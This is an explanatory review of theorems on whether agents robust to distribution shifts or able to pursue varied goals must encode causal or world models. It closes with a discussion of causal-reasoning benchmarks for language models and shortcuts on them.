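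Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here γ(0) = 0, and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ while δ is small compared with the utility that the best policy obtains.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy after any shift that changes the variables' mechanisms, including non-local shifts. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small amount ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε.

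The model in Theorem 3 works for any utility that depends on the variables in it. An agent that can pursue one goal under every shift therefore has the information to pursue any other such goal in the same environment. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on narrow goals can produce general competence. They add that rewarding an agent for adapting well is not enough, because it cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify.

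### How choices reveal causes

The proof uses the points at which an agent switches from one option to another. The following simplified illustration has two options and variables that are either 0 or 1.

Suppose option A pays 1 if X = 1 and 0 otherwise, while option B always pays 0.6. We know the payoffs but not how often X equals 1, and the agent chooses without seeing X. In the unchanged environment it chooses B. We then tell it that somebody will set X to 1 in a fraction q of cases, and we gradually raise q. The average payoff of A is

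q × 1 + (1 − q) × P(X = 1)

If an optimal agent switches from B to A at q = 0.2, the two options must be worth the same at that point. So 0.2 + 0.8 × P(X = 1) = 0.6, and P(X = 1) is 0.5.

We tell the agent that somebody has set a second variable, Y, to 1. The payoffs don't depend directly on Y, but the agent now prefers A. It keeps choosing A until we mix in do(X = 0) at a rate of 0.25. At that point 0.75 × P(X = 1 | do(Y = 1)) = 0.6, so P(X = 1 | do(Y = 1)) is 0.8. Setting Y to 1 raised the probability that X equals 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, which shows that Y affects X.

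These numbers fit the earlier example of two variables that each equal 1 half the time and agree 80% of the time. Observational data could not show which variable caused the other, but the agent's choices do. If X caused Y, setting Y to 1 would leave P(X = 1) at 0.5, and the agent would still choose B.

We can also use the agent's choices to work out how often Y equals 1. Suppose that under do(Y = 0) the agent switches from B to A when we mix in do(X = 1) at a rate of 0.5. Then P(X = 1 | do(Y = 0)) is 0.2. If X and Y have no common cause, the original probability of 0.5 must be an average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by how often Y is 1 and 0. The weights must be equal, so P(Y = 1) is 0.5.

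We can find the causes of Y in the same way. Suppose under do(Z = 1) the agent prefers A until we mix in do(X = 0) at a rate of about 0.19. Then P(X = 1 | do(Z = 1)) is about 0.74. If Z affects X only through Y, this is an average of 0.8 and 0.2 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) is 0.9. To test whether Z also affects X directly, we hold Y fixed and change Z. If the switching point stays the same, there is no direct effect.

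The general proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time. If a variable has many values, an intervention first merges them into two, so that there is only one unknown probability to solve for. Some variables matter only through what the agent observes, such as a fault in a thermometer that it relies on. For these, the proof hides all the agent's observations except one. The basic equation is the same throughout:

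Δ = −q × Δ₀ / (1 − q)

Here Δ is the average advantage of one option over another in the environment we are asking about. Δ₀, which we can work out from the utility function, is that advantage when an intervention fixes the variables that determine the payoffs. At the first switching point, q is 0.2 and Δ₀ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so Δ is −0.1. This matches the difference between the original average payoffs, which were 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B.

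### What happens when the agent makes mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. In the illustration, A yields 0.5 + 0.5q on average, so an agent whose regret never exceeds 0.02 could switch anywhere between q = 0.16 and q = 0.24. The table shows what we would infer from the earliest and latest of these switching points.

| Largest regret | Possible switching points | Inferred P(X = 1) |
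|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.60 |

Weak causal links are lost first. If setting Y to 1 instead of 0 raised P(X = 1) only from 0.48 to 0.52, an agent with a regret of 0.02 could switch at the same point for both values of Y. Richens and Everitt's procedure adds an arrow only when the error ranges do not overlap, so it can miss real causal links but never adds false ones.

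*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Theorem 2 depends on three unstated conditions:

- The agent does not choose at random between options.
- Its regret is small for every observation it might make, and not only on average.
- It switches between two options only once, close to the correct point.

The second condition could matter in practice, because an agent with low average regret may still choose badly in rare situations, and its choices there would be poor evidence about the environment. The third condition is harmless in the two-option illustration. Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by drawing random values of q and counting how often the agent chooses each option. An agent that wavered between A and B would waver only within the range in the table, so the estimate would also fall within that range.

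Richens and Everitt tested how well they could recover causal structure from an agent's imperfect choices in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had two options and two latent binary variables, one of which could affect the other. The payoffs, the probabilities and the direction of the effect were random. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the algorithm found the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

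The simulation calculated the best options from the true causal model and then added mistakes. It therefore tests the method of inferring causal structure from choices, but not whether trained systems make the kind of choices the method requires.

The method could be useful where researchers can change variables but not observe them. Richens and Everitt describe two diseases that doctors can treat but cannot detect directly. By curing one and recording how a doctor's use of painkillers changes, a researcher could learn how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

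### What a doctor or a classifier has to know

Richens and Everitt's main example of an agent that has to adapt is a doctor. Suppose a doctor uses patients' symptoms and medical history to assess their risk, and then moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, and the doctor can't experiment to find out how this changes what each symptom indicates. To assess patients well after any such change, a doctor or a medical AI needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

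In a talk about the theorem, Richens and Everitt describe an AI trained on records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. Suppose 20% of people have a certain disease, and 90% of those who have it take painkillers, compared with 10% of everyone else. Someone who chooses to take painkillers then has a 69% probability of having the disease. But if a doctor prescribes painkillers to someone for an unrelated reason, the probability is still 20%. An AI that always treats taking painkillers as a sign of the disease will give that person bad advice.

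The theorem also limits what is possible in transfer learning, where a system trained in one setting has to work in another. Suppose a classifier must predict Y from X, and that in its training data each variable equals 1 half the time and they agree in 80% of cases. The classifier then learns that in half of all future cases, chosen at random, somebody will set Y to 1. The best prediction for a case in which X is 0 depends on the direction of the arrow:

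- **If Y causes X,** as a disease causes a symptom, X will respond to the new value of Y. Among cases where X is 0, Y will be 1 in 43%, so the classifier should predict 0.
- **If X causes Y,** as exposure to a virus causes infection, X will stay as it was. Among cases where X is 0, Y will be 1 in 60%, so the classifier should predict 1.

The training data are the same in both cases, so no learning algorithm can get both right from those data alone. Richens and Everitt say that such tasks contain a hidden causal discovery problem. Examples of X from the new setting would help, even without the corresponding values of Y, because the share of cases where X equals 1 will rise from 50% to 65% if Y causes X and stay at 50% if X causes Y. An assumption about the form of the equations, such as additive noise, can also identify the causal direction in some cases.

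### Does the premise assume the conclusion?

A sceptic could object that the theorem is circular because it seems to assume the causal knowledge it is meant to prove. The agent has to choose well when told that somebody has set Y to 1, and it can't do that reliably without knowing what setting Y does.

Richens and Everitt accept that a question about the best policy after an intervention is itself a question about an intervention, but they still find their result surprising for two reasons. First, the theorem shows that the best choices determine every causal relation among the variables that influence the utility, including latent ones. In the illustration, choices between A and B revealed how often Y equals 1, although Y did not appear in the payoffs. Yet choosing well seems to require only a small part of a causal model, the part that describes how each intervention changes the expected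 utility of each option. Second, Theorems 2 and 3 together show that adapting to distribution shifts and discovering causes are equivalent, although they seem to be different problems.

Richens and Everitt also avoid a more direct form of circularity by making no assumption about how the agent arrives at its policies. Research on transportability, which studies when causal findings from one setting apply in another, had already shown what causal knowledge an agent needs if all its assumptions take the form of a causal graph. But neural networks also use other regularities, which might have been enough for low regret. The result does not follow from the causal hierarchy theorem either, since an agent might have needed far fewer facts than a complete causal model contains.

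These replies show that the theorem is not trivial, but the objection still limits its use. To apply the theorem to a particular AI system, we first have to establish that the system does well after a huge range of interventions, and by then we already know that it can handle a great many causal questions. The theorem may be more useful for showing the limits of training. If a system's training data and built-in assumptions do not identify the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts.

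### Fewer shifts, and what a policy determines

The theorem's shifts include arbitrary changes to every variable, even latent ones, and many of these would never happen. A system that copes only with realistic changes may know much less. In the illustration, an agent that has to handle only changes to X needs to know how often X equals 1, but nothing about Y. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much. The theorems also keep the agent's goal fixed, whereas *General agents contain world models* (2025) is about agents that adapt to new goals.

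Even for an agent that meets the full requirement, the theorem describes only what its policy determines. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that we can calculate each from the other. The agent need not contain a separate model of the environment that it consults when choosing. If a designer stored the correct switching point for every pair of interventions in a table, a program that looked up its choices there would satisfy the theorem without ever calculating any effects.

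*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an earlier post in the same series, calls the term "world model" misleading for this reason. It compares the result with the classic economics theorem that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising a utility function, whether or not they calculate utilities.

The post also points out that the recovered model depends on the variables the questioner uses. One researcher could ask a language model how to act after changes to sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, while another could ask about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. If the answers were good enough, each researcher would recover a causal graph, but the graphs would share no variables. The post suggests treating such a graph as the causal beliefs implied by the system's behaviour. On that reading, the theorem is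 not evidence about which concepts the system uses internally.

### Agents that nobody tells about the change

The same post objects that it is unnatural to tell the agent which intervention has occurred, because real agents have to work this out from what they observe. One of the theorem's authors replied in a comment that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without being told would do just as well if it were told and ignored the information, so the theorem applies to it too.

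The reply is logically correct, but fewer agents will meet the condition. Suppose somebody sets X to 0 or 1 in the illustration, and the agent gets no information about which. Always choosing A gives a regret of 0.6 if X is 0, and always choosing B gives a regret of 0.4 if X is 1. The best the agent can do is choose A 40% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.24 in both cases. Causal knowledge can't reduce this, because the agent doesn't know which change it is facing.

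Given time, an agent can infer the change from what happens. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines what the agent must then keep in memory. For example, a robot may reach a fork in a corridor that looks the same in two buildings, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If the robot does well in both buildings, its memory when it reaches the fork must be different in each.

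Yamin and colleagues also calculate how much the robot's memory must differ between the two buildings. Suppose any good policy reaches the fork, a wrong turn lowers the reward by 0.5, and the fork comes early enough that the discounting of later rewards is negligible. If the robot's regret is at most 0.05, the two distributions of its memory must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

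This conclusion is much weaker than saying the robot has a causal model, because the robot needs to remember only which building it is in. A second theorem comes closer by adding test goals whose values depend only on what happens immediately after an action. If the memory contains enough information to predict these values, it also contains enough to approximate the probabilities of the next state after each action. But the value of such a goal is already a prediction about an action's effect, so the circularity objection is stronger here than it is against Richens and Everitt.

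*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent that starts with a causal model can plan when it doesn't know what shift has occurred. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of current state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities as it acts. The paper proves that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on.

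### Agents that change their environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what we usually call acting. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without it. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through the environment.

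Their workshop paper uses the example of an AI that controls a sprinkler. The AI knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet, and the AI gets a reward for wet grass but a penalty for using the sprinkler.

Ceriscioli and Mohan drop the old assumption but require us to know which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. The decision must also affect the utility directly, as it does here through the cost of water. In the sprinkler example, we would have to know how the sprinkler and rain together determine whether the grass is wet. We could then work out from the AI's choices how the chance of rain depends on the month.

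In another of their examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns 1 if its choice matches a variable A. The choice also affects a variable B, and we want to know whether B affects A. Setting B from outside cuts it off from the agent's choice, so the switching-point method works as before. Under do(B = 0), the agent chooses 0 until we mix in do(A = 1) at a rate of 2/7. Both choices must be worth the same at that point:

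5/7 × P(A = 0) = 5/7 × P(A = 1) + 2/7

So P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) is 0.7. The same calculation under do(B = 1) gives 0.1, which shows that B affects A. But we could not have learned this way that the choice affects B, because we assumed it.

For a single decision, then, the proof does not derive the direct effects of the agent's own actions, which are the effects the agent most obviously needs to know. Ceriscioli and Mohan narrow this gap in tasks with many steps by applying their method to two consecutive steps at a time and treating the earlier action as an ordinary variable. They can then learn how that action changes the next state, and need to know in advance only the effects an action has within its own step.

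This works if the environment follows the same rules at every step. On a farm, irrigation makes dry soil wetter but has almost no effect on soil that rain has already saturated. If both steps fall in the rainy season, the method will indicate that irrigation does not affect soil moisture. One solution is to include the time of year in the state description, but the agent must then also cope with interventions on the time of year.

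Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider several agents in one environment. If all the agents but one follow fixed policies, we can treat their decisions as ordinary variables. If the remaining agent is robust, its choices are enough to recover the causal model and work out the best policies for the others.

The workshop paper covers only agents with zero regret and leaves imperfect agents to later work. The method would also be slow for large systems, because in the worst case it has to test every combination of the variables' values. With 20 binary variables there are more than a million combinations, and finding each switching point takes many queries to the agent.

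## Does pursuing many goals require a causal model, or only a predictive one?

The agents in the previous section had one goal and had to cope with changes to their environment. Many AI systems instead work in an environment that stays much the same, but people keep asking them for different things. A household robot might have to clean the kitchen today and find a lost key tomorrow. The idea that an agent needs a model of the world to handle such varied goals is much older than the theorems about causal models.

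### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which are devices that keep an outcome steady. Suppose a regulator raises and lowers the blind in a greenhouse. On sunny days the temperature is 20°C with the blind down and 30°C with it up. On cloudy days it is 20°C with the blind up and 10°C with it down. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy of outcomes, where entropy is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. Here the optimal regulator lowers the blind on sunny days and raises it on cloudy ones, which keeps the temperature at 20°C.

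An optimal controller never produces different temperatures on days with the same weather. If it sometimes produced 20°C and sometimes 30°C on sunny days, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever temperature is more common overall. If two actions lead to the same temperature, the controller can drop one. The simplest optimal controller therefore takes one fixed action for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call such a controller a model of the weather, and conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

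The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, and that a regulator that just copied this state to its output would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that ignores the state can also qualify. For example, if a greenhouse stayed at 20°C in any weather with its blind down, a controller that always kept the blind down would count as a "model" of the weather.

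Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a memory and a choice of tasks. Suppose a night nurse tests a patient for an infection and leaves a note for the morning doctor, who will know which drugs are available. One test result means a 20% chance of infection and another means 30%. If the only drug is worth giving when the chance is above 50%, the nurse can leave the same note in both cases. If the doctor might instead have a milder drug that is worth giving above 25%, the two notes must differ. With enough possible drugs, the doctor can always choose correctly only if the exact probability can be worked out from the note. If the note must also be as short as possible, two test results that imply the same probability must lead to the same note.

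The repaired theorem has four conditions:

- The decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to remember some of it.
- The regulator stores as little information as possible.
- Later information can select among enough different tasks.

The regulator's memory must then correspond exactly to its probabilities for the state of the system. These probabilities are beliefs about the current state, such as whether the patient has an infection, but they are not yet a model of what an action will do.

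### Extracting a model from choices between goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a theorem about predicting the effects of actions. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and don't change over time. Here, a world model is an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

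The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either in the next step or eventually. More complex goals are sequences of these sub-goals, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could have the goal of either carrying out a repair step by step or finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5 and the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

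The agent's choices between incompatible goals reveal the probabilities. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts to pick up a cup, but we don't know this. We offer it two goals, each requiring ten attempts. It can either press a red button and then succeed at most k times, or press a blue button and then succeed more than k times. It can't fail on purpose, because both goals prescribe the same action for each attempt.

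| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An optimal robot switches to red at k = 7, so we estimate the success rate as 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields a complete world model. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it works for any agent architecture.

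Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and no failures, this is 0.10 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. Agents that fail more often can provide equally accurate estimates, but only if they meet their failure rate on longer goals:

| Failure rate | Depth for an error of at most 0.10 | Depth for an error of at most 0.05 |
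|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 401 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 2,001 |

Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error bound at a depth of 51 with no failures is about 0.02, which is larger than P itself, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore do well without learning about rare events.

The proof requires only a small family of either-or goals, but the resulting model, like Richens and Everitt's causal model, contains enough information to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

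### Does the extraction work on imperfect agents?

Richens, Abel and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities well from agents with enough training. The table shows the average error.

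| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking about goals deeper than 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably comes mostly from what the agents had not learned, since more training greatly reduced it.

These agents were designed to plan with an explicit world model. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from choices alone. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

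### Short-sighted agents and agents with one goal

Agents that optimize only for the next step do not need such a model. Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons, and its goal is always to turn on a particular light immediately. It needs to know only which button is more likely to work. If the buttons work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens, Abel and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent put no limit on any transition probability.

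These goals give us nothing to compare the probability with. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) adds a comparison by letting the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent chooses correctly, and prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, the event's probability is between 60% and 70%. This works even if the event is only one step away. In the cup example, the number of successes served the same purpose as the lottery.

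Nayebi needs the agent to do well only on average. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

where regret is the shortfall as a share of the best possible chance of success. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. If the average regret is 0.005, the limit rises to about 0.11.

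An agent with one long-term goal falls between these cases. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent whose reward depends only on its current state. With n states and m actions, a policy without memory or randomness chooses one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If we know nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, because swapping the effects of the actions turns an environment that suits one policy into one that suits another. Finding out which policy is best therefore gives us log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

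With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information about its environment. A full model of the same environment contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides on average less than a fortieth of a bit about each. It can't provide more, because 46 bits are enough to write down the whole policy. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, whether the agent maximises its total, discounted or average reward. Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended it to policies that are only nearly optimal.

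### What goals leave open about causes

A model of transition probabilities is causal in one respect, because it predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. This holds only if no hidden factor affects both the action and its result, as the blocks' weight did for the robot operator in an earlier section. The setting of Richens, Abel and colleagues meets this condition because the agent observes the full state.

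The model doesn't need to include the causal relations between variables that change at the same time. Suppose a machine has a button that resets two lights, X and Y, which then match 80% of the time, like the variables in earlier examples. An agent with goals such as "get both lights on within three presses" needs to know only how often each combination of on and off occurs, not which light controls the other.

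The causal direction matters only if somebody changes the machine, for example so that Y is always on. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

The example shows that pursuing goals leaves some causal questions open. But the two theorems do not by themselves establish a strict ranking, because Richens and Everitt's original theorem about adaptation excluded decisions that affect the environment, whereas the theorem about goals concerns those effects.

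The boundary also depends on what the agent can do. If the machine had a second button that forced Y on without directly affecting X, the transition probabilities for that button would show whether X responds. An agent that used both buttons well for sufficiently many long goals would have to know the direction of causation. An agent that can set more variables separately may need to learn more of the causal graph to achieve its goals.

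As with the robot world models discussed earlier, even perfect transition probabilities generally do not determine counterfactuals. Nayebi notes an exception for deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result.

### Agents that act at random or cannot observe everything

The original theorem about goals covers only agents that never choose at random and always observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. This limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would succeed half the time, even though its choices would reveal nothing. Since the best possible chance of success is never more than 1, the robot's failure rate would be at most 0.5.

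Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that do not choose at random. Each goal offers a choice between two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row, instead of combining every possible order of successes and failures. If an action succeeds 20% of the time, an optimal agent will prefer seven failures in a row (21% likely) to one success, but will prefer one success to eight failures in a row (17%). From these two choices, we can work out that the probability of success is between 18.8% and 20.4%.

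When extended to hidden states, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In complete darkness and with unlimited time, the cup robot can press a button and then move at random until it has made the ten attempts, without ever finding out whether it achieved the goal. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and to make it the robot must know the success rate. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on defining goals by the true state. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in the dark could be optimal without knowing how its environment works. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

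Nayebi defines goals by what the agent observes. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. These bets can reveal the agent's predictions, but not always the hidden process behind the observations, because different processes can produce the same ones.

The bets also limit what the agent can forget while keeping its regret low, as the fork in the corridor did in the previous section. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain event will follow 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way, so in one of them it will win only 10% of the time when it could have won 90%. Its regret, averaged over the two cases, is about 0.44. An agent with lower average regret on such pairs must remember the two histories differently in at least some of them.

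Besides proving the theorem about memory described in the previous section, Yamin and colleagues tested what trained agents remember. Their agents had to take the correct branch at a fork, but in some episodes the up and down controls were swapped without warning. Choosing a branch at random would have succeeded 50% of the time. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, and they often failed because they did not commit to either branch. Agents that received a short record of recent states and actions reached 88%, and agents with a recurrent memory reached 75% to 78%.

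On the first visit to the fork, a simple classifier could not predict from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried a branch and returned, the classifier was at least 97% accurate. Recurrent agents that were told about the controls also succeeded only 78% of the time, so much of the remaining failure probably came from difficulties in training. The experiment supports the claim about memory, but the agents needed to remember only one fact.

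### A model in the policy and a model in use

Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, these extraction results concern only what can be inferred from a policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the encoded model, for example to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still states that a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

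A program that looks up its choices in a table, like the one in the previous section, could also pass the either-or tests. But for these goals, a compact table is similar to a model. In the cup example, the best choice changes only once as k rises, so the shortest way to store the choices is to record where the change occurs. This amounts to storing the success rate to the nearest tenth. An agent with very limited memory would therefore end up with something close to a list of transition probabilities. Wentworth's repaired theorem relies on the same pressure to save space. Neural networks don't necessarily store information in the most compact way, so this pressure makes an internal model more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

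Even an agent that stored the probabilities might not use them in every task. A robot could look up the cup's success rate when choosing between the two buttons, but follow a fixed routine when clearing a table. To find out whether the agent uses a stored probability in a given task, researchers would have to change the value inside the agent and observe whether its behaviour changed to match.

A model can also exist only in an observer's description. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. They can prove this for a wide range of systems because they make no claim about how those systems work inside.

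Richens, Abel and colleagues describe a procedure for recovering what an agent believes, including its mistakes. Suppose a robot thinks that its pushes succeed 78% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If it plans consistently with that belief, the procedure will return a figure near 78%. But this version of the theorem assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't prove that an agent has one.

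The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He argued that "the world is its own best model" and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a continuous loop of sensing and acting. Harwood and colleagues note that Brooks was writing when engineers built representations of the world into AI systems by hand, and that his argument leaves open whether successful systems rely on implicit models.

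Brooks's argument works well for knowledge of the present. A robot that can see the cup does not have to remember where it is. But the robot can't learn how often its grip will hold by looking at the cup, and it needs to know that to choose between the red and blue buttons. A robot with one fixed task can manage with much less knowledge, as the 46-bit example shows.

The theorem about goals also assumes that the agent succeeds without practice. A robot that could try the grip many times before pressing a button would not need to know the success rate before it started practicing, although it would have a good estimate by the time it chose.

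## Do language models answer questions about interventions by causal reasoning?

Researchers can ask a language model what an intervention would do, whereas they have to infer a robot's knowledge from its choices. To answer correctly whether a thermometer will show a lower temperature at the top of a mountain, the model can rely on the many texts that say it gets colder with altitude. But if the question is about a made-up system whose rules appear only in the question, the model has to work out the answer from those rules.

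Knowing causal facts and reasoning causally are separate abilities. A model that only knew causal facts could give good advice about common illnesses, but not about a company's own software or a hospital ward where something unusual has changed.

### The dispute of 2023

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models on several kinds of causal question. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that the models did well on counterfactual questions and outperformed earlier methods. It adds that these questions were simple, typically describing one event and asking what would have happened without it. For example, a question might say that a man missed his train and ask what would have happened if he had caught it, which a model could answer using only general knowledge about trains.

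The best-known sceptical reply, *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), came the same year. It points out that text can contain causal facts, which gives language models a way around the causal hierarchy theorem's apparent implication that no amount of observational data can teach a model about interventions. A table of altitudes and temperatures only records observations of the atmosphere, but an encyclopedia article may state that altitude affects temperature. The paper conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly when they have picked up correlations between such statements, and so recite causal knowledge as a parrot would.

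This would explain some typical errors, because texts also contain false causal claims. Zhao and colleagues describe another error, "causal hallucination", in which GPT models assumed causal relations between unrelated events. One possible reason is that people often write that one event led to another, but rarely that two events were unrelated.

The conjecture leaves open whether language models can reason causally. Text also contains worked examples of causal reasoning, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn a general procedure from records. The conjecture can be tested, because it predicts that models will fail on systems that no text describes.

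### Two tests with unfamiliar systems

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, tested this with a set of more than 200,000 questions called Corr2Cause. Each question lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables, which have letters for names, and says that there are no hidden variables. The model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. For example:

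- A and B are independent, and both correlate with C. It follows that A directly causes C, because only a collider fits.
- A, B and C all correlate, but A and B are independent given C. It does not follow that A directly causes C, because two chains and a fork all fit.

The correct answer is yes only if the claim holds in every Markov-equivalent graph. A model could therefore get every answer right by carrying out the PC algorithm. None of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did much better than random guessing. Training on the questions helped, but the trained models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

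Jin and other colleagues also released CLadder in 2023, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. The program chooses a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and calculates the answer. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, each question states everything needed to answer it, including the graph. A question about the hospital, for instance, would give the causal relations between severity, treatment and recovery, list some recovery rates, and ask whether treatment makes recovery more likely.

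The first models tested on CLadder scored slightly above chance. Replacing ordinary nouns with nonsense words barely changed their scores, which suggested that the models weren't relying on familiar facts. Because the program can always produce new questions, it also seemed that models couldn't score well by memorising answers.

### Rising scores and a simple shortcut

Scores on CLadder have risen greatly since then. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and tested old and new models on them. Recent models that reason at length before answering regularly scored above 90%.

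But a far simpler program did nearly as well. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included each question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained phrases such as "more likely" or "decrease". The random forest got 87% of the answers right without any information about the causal graph.

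One pattern it could use concerns the average effect of a treatment. Many such questions have this form:

P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = p₁ and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = p₂. Will do(X = 1) increase the chance that Y = 1?

The answer is nearly always yes if p₂ is larger than p₁ and no if it is smaller, or the reverse if the question asks about a decrease. Comparing p₁ and p₂ is correct when nothing confounds X and Y, but it would give the wrong answer with the hospital's overall recovery rates.

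Comparing the first two probabilities can also work for questions that contain as many as seven. Suppose a question lists the hospital's recovery rates separately for each severity, starting with 80% for untreated mild patients and 90% for treated ones. The shortcut gives the answer yes, which is correct because the treatment also helps severe patients. But if the treatment instead lowered the recovery rate of severe patients from 50% to 30%, the shortcut would still give the answer yes, even though the overall recovery rate would be 60% if everyone were treated and 65% if nobody were. A test needs many cases like this to distinguish shortcuts from reasoning.

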